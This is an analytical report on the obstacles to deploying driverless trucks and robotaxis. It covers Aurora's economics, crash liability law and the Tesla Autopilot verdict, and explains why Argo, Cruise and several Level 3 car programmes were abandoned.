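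Using the truck for more hours could save more than that. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that its trucks for one customer were averaging over 4,000 miles a week, or about 225,000 a year. Suppose owning a truck costs $40,000 a year. If a human drives it 100,000 miles a year, ownership costs 40 cents a mile. At 225,000 miles, it would cost about 18 cents, a saving of 22 cents. The total saving would then be about 37 cents a mile. Much of the 22 cents disappears if trucks wear out with mileage more than with age.

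### What Aurora has run since 2025

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Within weeks, a person was back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for an observer because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora said its system didn't need the observer, who did not drive, so it still counted the trips as driverless.

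Aurora had five trucks in operation by October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). It had driven 370,000 miles that it counts as driverless by April 2026 and 440,000 by June, and its network had grown to 12 routes. Aurora reports that its system has caused no collisions. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that caused one collision every million miles on average would still have about a 64 per cent chance of causing none in 440,000.

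In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built by International and intended to run without an observer. Aurora expects the new equipment to cost less than half as much as the old. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, and that Roush, which fits the equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then. Hirschbach, a haulage company, has signed a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks.

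Aurora's finances still resemble those of a research company. In the first quarter of 2026, it had $1 million in revenue and an operating loss of $244 million. In the second quarter, revenue doubled to $2 million and the net loss was $270 million. At 85 cents a mile and 225,000 miles a year, each truck would bring in about $191,000. Aurora would need about 5,000 trucks to cover losses at that rate, before the cost of supporting the trucks. It forecasts that 200 trucks will bring in revenue at a rate of $80 million a year, but that figure is based on its more expensive full service, with each truck driving about 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile.

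Paccar's request for an observer is hard to fit into any of the predictions. Texas allowed the trucks to run with no one aboard, and Aurora believed they could do so safely. Paying an observer removed most of the saving. Aurora needed more than a year to plan a way around the request, using another manufacturer's truck, but the plan required no new invention, so the delay looks more commercial than technical. The delay also shows that a company may need its supplier's consent as well as the state's.

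Aurora's choice of Texas is weaker evidence of which obstacle matters most, because the state is attractive for reasons of cost, technology and law. It has dry weather on many routes, permissive rules and some of the country's busiest freight traffic, including the trade that crosses the border at Laredo. Weather clearly played some part, since in May 2026 Aurora was still preparing software to let its trucks drive without a human in heavier rain.

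California may show whether the law, driving conditions or cost matters most in determining where driverless trucks run. The state kept driverless heavy trucks off its roads until 2026, when it joined most other states in allowing them. Aurora has been extending its network west from Fort Worth through El Paso towards Phoenix, and Los Angeles is the obvious next stop. If its trucks soon cross into California, the law was probably the main obstacle. If the route still ends in Arizona after a few years, the more likely reason will be California's mountain passes and traffic, or the cost of operating there.

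## Who pays when a driverless car crashes, and does this delay deployment?

A permit lets a company put driverless cars on the road, but the company must still pay for the harm they cause. When a person causes a crash, that person's insurer usually pays. When a driverless car causes one, the injured person will seek compensation from the company that built or runs it. Some lawyers think this change could keep a car off the market even if it crashed far less often than people do, which would make the law itself an obstacle.

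### How responsibility moves from driver to company

In most claims after an ordinary crash, the injured person has to show that the driver was negligent, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care, for example by reading a text message while driving. The driver's insurer then pays, but only up to the policy limit. In California that limit can legally be as low as $30,000 for one person's injuries, which may not cover a long hospital stay.

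Product liability is a maker's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) describe three kinds of defect in American law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a radar unit with a loose connection. It has a warning defect if the maker left out instructions that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced such a risk. Marchant and Lindor expected design defects to matter most for driverless cars, because modern factories make few errors and makers can easily disclose the risks they know about.

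At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, so the driver is usually the first to be blamed. At Level 3 responsibility can shift during a trip, and a lawsuit may depend on whether the car alerted the driver to take over in time. Mercedes-Benz has said it will accept liability while its Level 3 system is driving. At Level 4 there is no driver to sue, but a robotaxi company may face a product claim over its software and a negligence claim over how it runs the service, for example if it keeps using freeways after learning of a fault.

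Automated cars could make the roads far safer and still leave carmakers paying for more crashes. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of 130. If automated cars reduced all crashes by 82 per cent, as Waymo's have reduced injury crashes, there would be about 985. If other drivers caused a third of those, carmakers would be liable for about 657, five times as many as the 130 that vehicle faults caused before.

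### The Hand rule

Courts need a way to decide which precautions a company should have taken. The best-known one comes from Learned Hand, an American judge who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the Hand rule, a company owes a precaution when its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the harm, L:

B < P × L

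For a driverless car, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of a crash. Take automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane. Suppose it costs $50 per car and, over the car's life, prevents a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash that would do $10 million of harm:

P × L = $10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $100

The feature costs less than that, so the company is obliged to include it. But a car that reacts to objects beside the road may also brake for hazards that don't exist, and the car behind may hit it. If these false alarms add a one-in-500 chance of a $30,000 collision, they cost another $60 per car on average. This raises the full cost of the feature to $110, so the company is no longer obliged to include it.

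Marchant and Lindor worry that juries won't do this calculation fairly. A company should be judged on what it knew when it made the car, but by the time of the trial somebody has been hurt, and $50 seems a trivial price for a feature that would have prevented the injury. An expert witness can almost always find some change to complex software that would have avoided the crash. The jury will then compare the company's software with a slightly better version, and it may not help the company much that both drive more safely than people.

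The rule also requires more of companies with large fleets. A software fix that costs $5 million to develop comes to $1,250 per car for a fleet of 4,000 but $5 per car for a fleet of a million, so a small company may reasonably skip a precaution that a large one must take.

### Could liability block a safer car?

Marchant and Lindor mainly argue that liability could discourage companies from building automated cars that would make everyone safer. A company pays for the crashes its cars cause but earns nothing directly for those they prevent.

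One precedent is from 1986, when Congress limited the liability of childhood vaccine makers because it feared that lawsuits would drive many of them out of business. In another, from the 1990s, General Motors argued in court that a pickup truck with a fuel tank outside its frame was safer overall than most vehicles. A jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. An appeals court later overturned that verdict, so the case is better evidence of how juries react than of what companies end up paying. Marchant and Lindor also cite research on "betrayal aversion", people's especially strong anger at a safety device that hurts someone.

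A simple calculation shows how much more expensive each crash would have to become. Let r be the fraction by which the automated car reduces crashes, and k the cost of each remaining crash to the company, as a multiple of what it costs a human driver's insurer. Total liability rises when:

(1 − r) × k > 1

If r is 0.82, the break-even value of k is 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6. The company would pay less in total than human drivers' insurers do now as long as each crash cost it less than about 5.6 times what a crash costs them.

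There are good reasons to expect k to be above 1. A driver's insurance policy has a limit, and a jury can award far more than that against a large company. Lawsuits over software also need expensive experts. But a robotaxi records its crashes with cameras and lidar, which should shorten arguments about what happened. Ride-hailing companies already carry much larger policies than most private drivers, so k is probably lower when the comparison is with an Uber ride.

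Even below the break-even point, a carmaker may pay more than it does now, because it currently pays for very few of its customers' mistakes. It could recover the money through its prices. Suppose an owner pays $1,200 a year for liability insurance. At r = 0.82 and k = 3, the carmaker would expect to pay $648 instead. If it charged the owner that amount, the owner would still save $552. Charging for liability this way works as long as total liability falls, so the same break-even point applies.

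Marchant and Lindor accept that makers can pass on some of the cost, but argue that buyers undervalue products that reduce future risks. This is a fair objection to a higher purchase price, but a weaker one to a monthly fee that replaces an insurance bill the owner already pays.

A robotaxi company has an easier position, because it pays for insurance itself and keeps any saving. If liability insurance for a human-driven taxi cost 10 cents a mile, equivalent cover for a robotaxi would cost 5.4 cents at k = 3 and 18 cents at k = 10. Because nearly half of the robotaxi's miles are empty, the extra 8 cents at k = 10 would add about 15 cents per passenger mile. That is only 5 per cent of the assumed $3.08 cost of carrying a passenger a mile in Waymo's Jaguars, and using a cheaper car would save several times as much.

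### Proposals to change the rules

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that existing law could handle driverless car crashes if courts applied it sensibly. Cars with the same software drive similarly, so an insurer can estimate their risk from the whole fleet's record. A maker that had tested its system properly and told buyers about the remaining risk, for instance through the insurance premium, would have met its main duties, though it would still pay for crashes caused by malfunctions. Geistfeld's approach would remove much of the judgment in hindsight that worries Marchant and Lindor, but it depends on courts accepting a fleet's record as a defense against an injured person's claim.

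Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two other American law professors, would replace most such lawsuits. Their proposal, summarised in Public Citizen's *Manufacturers’ liability for crashes in automated vehicles*, would make manufacturers strictly responsible for crashes, meaning they would pay whether or not anybody proved a defect. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares this to workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without a trial about fault.

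The proposal would probably lower k, since nobody would have to argue about software in court, but it would make companies pay for more crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,020. If human drivers' insurers pay in roughly half of their crashes, they would have paid for about 510. If Waymo paid for all 180 of its own, the break-even k would be 510 ÷ 180, or about 2.8. The proposal would therefore help a company only if it made each claim much cheaper.

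Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed in 2020 that companies should pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Suppose two automated cars collide and cause $100,000 in harm. Under ordinary rules, the companies might split that sum, so each would have too little reason to prevent the crash. Under Shavell's rule, each would pay the state the full $100,000, and the victims would claim on their own insurance. Each company would then gain from any precaution that cost less than the whole harm it prevented.

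Shavell designed the rule for roads on which automated cars are the norm. Applying it now would make launching a service more expensive, because companies would pay twice for the same harm. The state could return the money through lower taxes, but returning it in proportion to each company's crashes would undo the incentive to avoid them.

### What the insurance data show

The best public data on claims come from a study by Waymo employees and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The study compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of human driving (Waymo, 2024). Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims per mile.

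Liability claims suit this question better than crash counts because they leave out many crashes for which somebody else pays. But Waymo had only nine property claims, against an expected 78, and two injury claims, against an expected 26. With so few injury claims, the true average could plausibly be as high as about six. At six, injury claims would be 77 per cent below the expected number, and the break-even k would fall from 12.5 to 4.3.

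A newer study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The study used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, so it provides little evidence about the latest software.

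| Measure | Reduction | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 68% | 3.1 |
| Injury crashes (IIHS) | 81% | 5.3 |
| Injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | 82% | 5.6 |
| Property damage claims (Swiss Re) | 88% | 8.3 |
| Injury claims (Swiss Re) | 92% | 12.5 |

The IIHS study helps to explain why claims fell further than crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often. The driver behind usually pays for such a crash, so someone other than Waymo should be paying for a larger share of its remaining crashes.

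None of these figures measures k. They are counts of crashes and claims, and do not include what Waymo paid to settle them. Claims can also arrive years after a crash. The data support the view that insurers could cover the ordinary cost of robotaxi crashes, but are much less informative about rare, very large awards.

### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

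McGee admitted driving carelessly and settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla. The judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings, as Stempel (2025) reports. She noted that McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, and that drivers might struggle to find information about its risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

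The victims' lawyers said the car should have prevented the use of Autopilot on that road, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This reply is strong on braking but weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching. It is harder to say whether either feature would have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone.

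In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives a figure of $329 million, which apparently includes McGee's share of the compensation. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

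Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

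The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, joined insurers and technology companies in supporting Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will lead carmakers to abandon new safety features. The Chamber's members have an interest in making this argument because they would pay for more verdicts like this one. A carmaker that fears such a verdict could instead keep its driver assistance and add a camera, or advertise it more modestly. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that one Tesla video, which turned out to be staged, said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

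For driverless cars, the verdict matters mainly because of its size. Punitive damages raised the amount Tesla owed to 5.7 times its share of the compensation. If a company settled 1,000 ordinary claims for $50,000 each, or $50 million in all, one further verdict of $243 million would raise its average cost per claim almost sixfold. That would be about enough to cancel the savings from an 82 per cent reduction in crashes. The average value of k therefore depends heavily on a few extreme cases, which nobody can yet predict from the record.

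Without a driver to share the blame, a company would also pay all the compensation, which in this case would have been about $129 million before punitive damages. Losing one such case every year would add roughly $1.20 to Waymo's cost per passenger mile at its present size, or 25 cents if its fleet were five times as large. Alphabet could survive that, but a start-up with a few hundred cars probably couldn't without insurance.

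Punitive damages also depend on what a company knew. In Florida, they require something close to a reckless disregard for human life. A company whose cars hit a road worker after two recalls for entering closed lanes would find it harder to rebut that accusation than a company that had no warning. Waymo has not named liability as a reason for leaving the freeways, but the risk of a lawsuit, like the risk to workers, would have been a reason to leave.

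### Britain, the European Union and the United States

Britain decided who should pay before it had any driverless services. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect, though the insurer may need to. An insurer can refuse to pay an owner who knowingly failed to install a critical safety update.

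The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The act also sets a safety standard that cars must meet before the government authorises them. These clear rules may help with trust as well as cost, since Deng and He found that some Chinese robotaxi users worried about who would be accountable for an accident.

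The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, so a maker may be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The victim still has to prove a defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely. These rules should make claims against carmakers easier to win. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the extreme verdicts that could push k up in America are less likely there.

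In the United States, liability remains mostly a matter of state law. Under federal law, meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself protect a maker from being sued. A self-driving bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would have kept that principle, but it never became law. In Florida, a proposal to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in a Senate committee in March 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The proposal would have allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. Before deploying automated cars in California, companies must show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

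A clear rule about who compensates crash victims is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for deploying driverless cars. Britain settled who would pay the victim in 2018, but it had no driverless passenger service by September 2026. Phoenix has had one since 2020 under ordinary American liability law. This suggests that uncertain liability isn't the main obstacle, but it doesn't prove that liability is unimportant, because Britain also lacked a complete system for authorising the cars.

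### Has liability changed a launch date?

No robotaxi operator or carmaker appears to have said publicly that liability changed its launch date. Companies list lawsuits among the risks in their annual reports, but those lists include almost anything that could go wrong. A company that delayed a launch over liability would have a reason not to say so, because a victim's lawyer could present the delay as proof that the company doubted its own car.

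Legal writers have been more willing to link liability to slower deployment. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment and consider them justified. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public that same year.

*The Problem with Driverless Cars* (Last, 2013) called liability the cars' "fatal flaw". It predicted that companies would have to either get the law changed or make drivers stay alert, which would leave the cars little better than cruise control. Tesla's Level 2 systems do rely on an alert driver, but Waymo accepted the liability risk without a change in the law, which Last thought no company could afford to do. A reader's comment under the post was closer to what happened. It suggested that makers could charge fees to cover their liability and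 might even profit from it.

Tesla's behaviour is evidence against the claim that large verdicts stop companies from automating. It launched its Austin robotaxi service weeks before the Benavides trial. In January 2026, five months after the verdict and before any appeal was decided, it began removing the safety monitors from some cars, which left it with more of the responsibility for any crash. Tesla may have expected to win on appeal.

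Volvo's experience suggests that accepting liability is also not enough to get a self-driving car onto the market. In 2015 the company promised to take full responsibility whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but ten years later it had not sold a car that could drive itself without supervision.

Liability may have more influence on suppliers, who share the legal risk but have less to gain. Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer back in its driverless trucks, citing their prototype parts. A truck maker would worry about being sued if one of those parts failed, though Paccar did not mention this. Liability probably also matters more for private cars, because a carmaker would remain responsible for thousands of vehicles it no longer maintains or controls, whereas a robotaxi operator can call its cars back to the depot the same night it discovers a fault.

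## Why did carmakers abandon systems they had already built?

Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and BMW each spent years developing cars that could drive themselves in some conditions, put them on public roads, and then gave them up. Audi and Stellantis announced systems that no customer ever used. Most of these companies said they could not make money from the technology, which seems to favour the economic answer. But a system may lose money because it does too little of the driving, which is a technical limit.

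### Argo AI

In 2017 Ford promised $1 billion to Argo AI, a new self-driving company in Pittsburgh. Ford then expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $2.6 billion in cash and engineering staff. Argo began driverless tests in Miami and Austin in May 2022, but its owners shut it down that October, before it had opened a driverless service to the public. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and Volkswagen €1.9 billion.

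On its earnings call that month, Ford (2022) gave both economic and technical reasons. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 and nobody had found a profitable way to run it at scale. He also said wide deployment needed breakthroughs, including neural networks that could learn to drive more safely than people in complicated cities, and cheaper sensors. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected profitable Level 4 services at scale to take at least five more years. Robotaxis still lose money four years later, so that forecast has held up.

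According to Ford, more money would not have solved the problem. The company had $32 billion in cash, and Lawler said it was not short of capital. Doug Field, who ran advanced product development, thought it was short of talented people. This suggests a technical obstacle, but Waymo had already been carrying members of the public in driverless cars near Phoenix for two years. An analyst on the call had also asked whether Ford was giving up because it couldn't keep up, which gave the company a reason to describe the difficulty as the whole industry's.

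Volkswagen, one of Argo's two main owners, then continued to develop a driverless electric van with technology from the supplier Mobileye. Ford, the other, moved several hundred Argo engineers to driver assistance and expected to sell a Level 3 system between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz's was still the only Level 3 system that had gone on sale in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, so Ford's more modest goal was evidently also taking longer than it had expected.

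### Cruise's expansion and the October crash

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, had about 100 robotaxis in San Francisco in September 2022. By November 2023 it had 950 cars and had expanded to Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami. It planned to be in more than a dozen cities in 2024, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). This growth was expensive, and Cruise lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023.

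San Francisco's government complained in January 2023 that Cruise's cars were stopping in traffic lanes and driving into emergency scenes. The state's Public Utilities Commission still voted 3–1 in August to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

Remote assistance explains little of Cruise's losses. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, said in November 2023 that remote staff helped its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, one helper could look after 33 cars if no two needed help at once. Cruise had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars, whereas Waymo had one for every 43 in early 2026. At an assumed $30 an hour per helper, Cruise's ratio cost only $1.50 to $2 per car per hour.

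The crash that ended the expansion happened in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed it in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at about 19 miles an hour. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

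The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Just before the impact, its lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software didn't recognize this, and the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped for good only after its sensors showed one rear wheel turning differently from the others.

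Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The faults it identified were fairly specific, and Cruise recalled all 950 cars in November to update their software, which fits the view that engineers can fix failures one at a time. But the car also lacked the general caution that would have made a person get out and look, and correcting a map does not give a car that caution.

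### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise met several public agencies the next day, and accounts of those meetings differ. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that Cruise showed the department a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

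Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. It concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full 45-second video to the regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept the department and NHTSA from seeing it all. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. The staff who attended decided to let the video "speak for itself", and did not mention the dragging when nobody asked about it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car touched the woman.

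The law firm found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But the firm was working for the companies under investigation and did not interview the regulators. A bad internet connection also can't explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.

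The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it halted its driverless cars nationwide within days. Vogt resigned in November, and the company cut 24 per cent of its staff in December. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than any penalty. Fortune (2024) reported a possible fine of $1.5 million, equal to about six hours of Cruise's losses at its early 2023 rate.

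Law and trust were therefore the immediate obstacles, although a driving error had set off the crisis. If Cruise had told the department on October 3 about the dragging, the department might still have suspended it over the cars' performance. But Cruise would then have had to fix only a technical fault, rather than also regain regulators' trust.

### Why General Motors stopped paying

GM ended Cruise's robotaxi work on December 10, 2024, fourteen months after the crash. No regulator required this, and Cruise had been back on public roads since May with people at the wheel. GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Rivard's *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (2024), and it expected the closure to save over $1 billion a year.

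GM's withdrawal was the most clearly economic one. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco, so city driving was possible but expensive, and GM had to decide whether to keep paying for it. But catching up with Waymo was expensive partly because Cruise's cars had driven badly and its managers had lost the regulators' trust. Cruise never resumed driverless rides with the corrected software, so there is no way to tell whether the fault would have returned.

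GM has since returned to automation, this time in cars it sells to private owners. In October 2025 it announced that drivers of the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ would be able to look away from the road on highways from 2028. Its Level 2 system, Super Cruise, was already available on more than 20 models in 2024, and owners were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Selling automation to private owners suits a carmaker's finances better than running taxis, because the customer buys the car and pays its running costs.

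### When it pays to wait

A company can sensibly postpone a project it expects to be profitable. Waiting is most likely to be sensible when the company can't recover what it spends, costs are falling, and it will soon know more about the market. Much self-driving spending is hard to recover because test results and custom software are worth little to anyone who isn't continuing the work. Ford looked for partners and outside funding for Argo before closing it.

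Suppose a carmaker can launch a robotaxi service this year for $5 billion. There is an even chance that the service will turn out to be worth $10 billion or only $2 billion. Launching now is worth, on average:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 5 = $1 billion

If the carmaker waits a year, the cost falls to $4 billion and it learns which case it is in. It then launches only in the good case. With future money discounted by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worth:

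0.5 × (10 − 4) ÷ 1.1 = $2.7 billion

The project is sound, but waiting is worth almost three times as much as launching now. Falling costs are only part of the reason. If the cost stayed at $5 billion, waiting would still be worth $2.3 billion, because the carmaker would avoid a $3 billion loss in the bad case. Launching now would also be worth $2.3 billion if the carmaker could get its $5 billion back after a year in the bad case.

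Launching now would be better than waiting if a year's delay let a rival take so much of the market that the good case was worth less than $6.2 billion. But if Waymo's lead had already cut the good case to $7 billion, launching now would lose $0.5 billion on average. GM's remark about a competitive market makes sense as a reason to leave only if GM believed it had already fallen behind. The calculation excludes the $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise, because stopping would not bring it back.

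Ford's reasoning was close to the example. Lawler described a choice between sizable near-term returns from driver assistance and a business with a "longer arc". Farley added that Ford would not necessarily have to create driverless technology itself, so it could buy it later. A company that thinks this way might give up on driverless cars even if it is confident that they will eventually work and make money. Its departure is therefore weak evidence that the technology has failed or that robotaxis can never be profitable.

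The example leaves out the disadvantages of waiting. Companies improve their software by driving, so a company that stops driving also stops learning, and its best engineers may go elsewhere. If every company waited for another to bring costs down, costs would fall much more slowly.

### Level 3 cars and their limits

The carmakers that built Level 3 systems needed people who were already buying an expensive car to pay extra to be able to look away from the road.

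| System | Top speed | First sold | Price | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8 Traffic Jam Pilot | 60 km/h | Never | None set | 2020 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | 60 km/h | Never | None set | 2025 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 95 km/h in Germany, 64 km/h in the US | 2022 | €6,000–€7,000, or $2,500 a year in the US | 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | 2024 | About €6,000 | 2026 |

Audi unveiled its Level 3 system in 2017 and sold the A8 with a lidar sensor, but never activated the software. German law already allowed Level 3 driving, but authorities had no international standard for approving a system for sale. Audi gave up in April 2020, two months before the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards adopted such a standard. If approval had been the only obstacle, Audi could have returned soon afterwards, but in early 2026 only BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 in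 Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Preparing an ageing model for approval may no longer have been worth the expense.

Mercedes-Benz got further and launched its system, Drive Pilot. Before the launch, Hetzner (2021) reported in *Tired of traffic jams?* that the company wanted a system that could take full responsibility for driving in certain situations. At the end of 2024, Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 kilometres an hour. The American version worked only on some freeways in California and Nevada, by day and in good weather.

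In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. Tobias Mueller, a spokesman, said the system did not benefit customers much and that a much better one would come in two or three years. The company also blamed the difficulty of getting approval state by state. It is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles an hour (130 kilometres an hour), WardsAuto reports. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* says that Mercedes-Benz has left the date of Level 3's return open, so Mueller's estimate may not be a firm schedule.

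BMW followed within weeks. Its system could drive in the dark, as BMW Group (2023) advertised at launch, but not in rain, in road works or below 3 degrees Celsius. According to BMWBlog, Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said that demand was too low for the system to be profitable and that BMW would return to higher levels of automation when it had a feasible business model.

Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, unveiled its Level 3 system in February 2025 and had shelved it by August. Three people familiar with the decision cited high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company mentioned only limited demand and said the technology was "ready to be deployed". It would not say how much it had spent. Stellantis had an interest in saying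 the system worked, and its claim is hard to check because nobody outside the company could buy one.

### Was "not profitable" the cause or the result?

S&P Global (2026), which forecasts car sales, concludes that early Level 3 systems worked technically but could not support a business. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that BMW's system remained a novelty for most buyers because it was expensive and worked only in limited conditions. It also argues that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver.

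A rough calculation supports TechInsights' view of demand. Suppose an owner spends half an hour a week in motorway jams that meet all of BMW's conditions. Over five years that comes to 130 hours, so a €6,000 system costs about €46 for each hour the driver can look away. If the system also worked at normal motorway speeds and in rain, the owner might use it for four hours a week, and the cost would fall to about €6 an hour. Many people who would refuse to pay €46 an hour would pay €6. On these assumptions, demand was weak largely because the system could do so little.

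The systems were narrow partly because of the law. The UN standard at first capped Level 3 at 60 kilometres an hour, and few countries have adopted the newer version, which allows 130. Germany has adopted it, but in early 2026 no carmaker there sold a Level 3 system that went faster than 95. A company that accepts liability for crashes, as Mercedes-Benz did, also has reason to be cautious about when its system may drive.

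Higher speeds are harder for technical reasons too. If a driver reading a book needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres in that time, and one at 130 travels about 360. The software has to handle whatever the car meets over that distance. Braking distance also rises with the square of speed, so it is almost five times as long at 130 as at 60. BMW's system left road works to the driver. That is a sensible way to deal with the situation that has led Waymo to stop driving on freeways, but it means the driver can never go to sleep.

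The evidence is mixed on whether more money would be enough. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that turning its newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require backup steering, braking and power, so that no single failure leaves the car out of control. Engineers know how to build these, which suggests an economic obstacle. But backup hardware does not help software interpret a lane closure in heavy rain, and no carmaker has yet sold a private car that can do this unsupervised. There is little public evidence of faults that came back after repairs, because the carmakers withdrew their systems for lack of buyers and did not report a particular failure.

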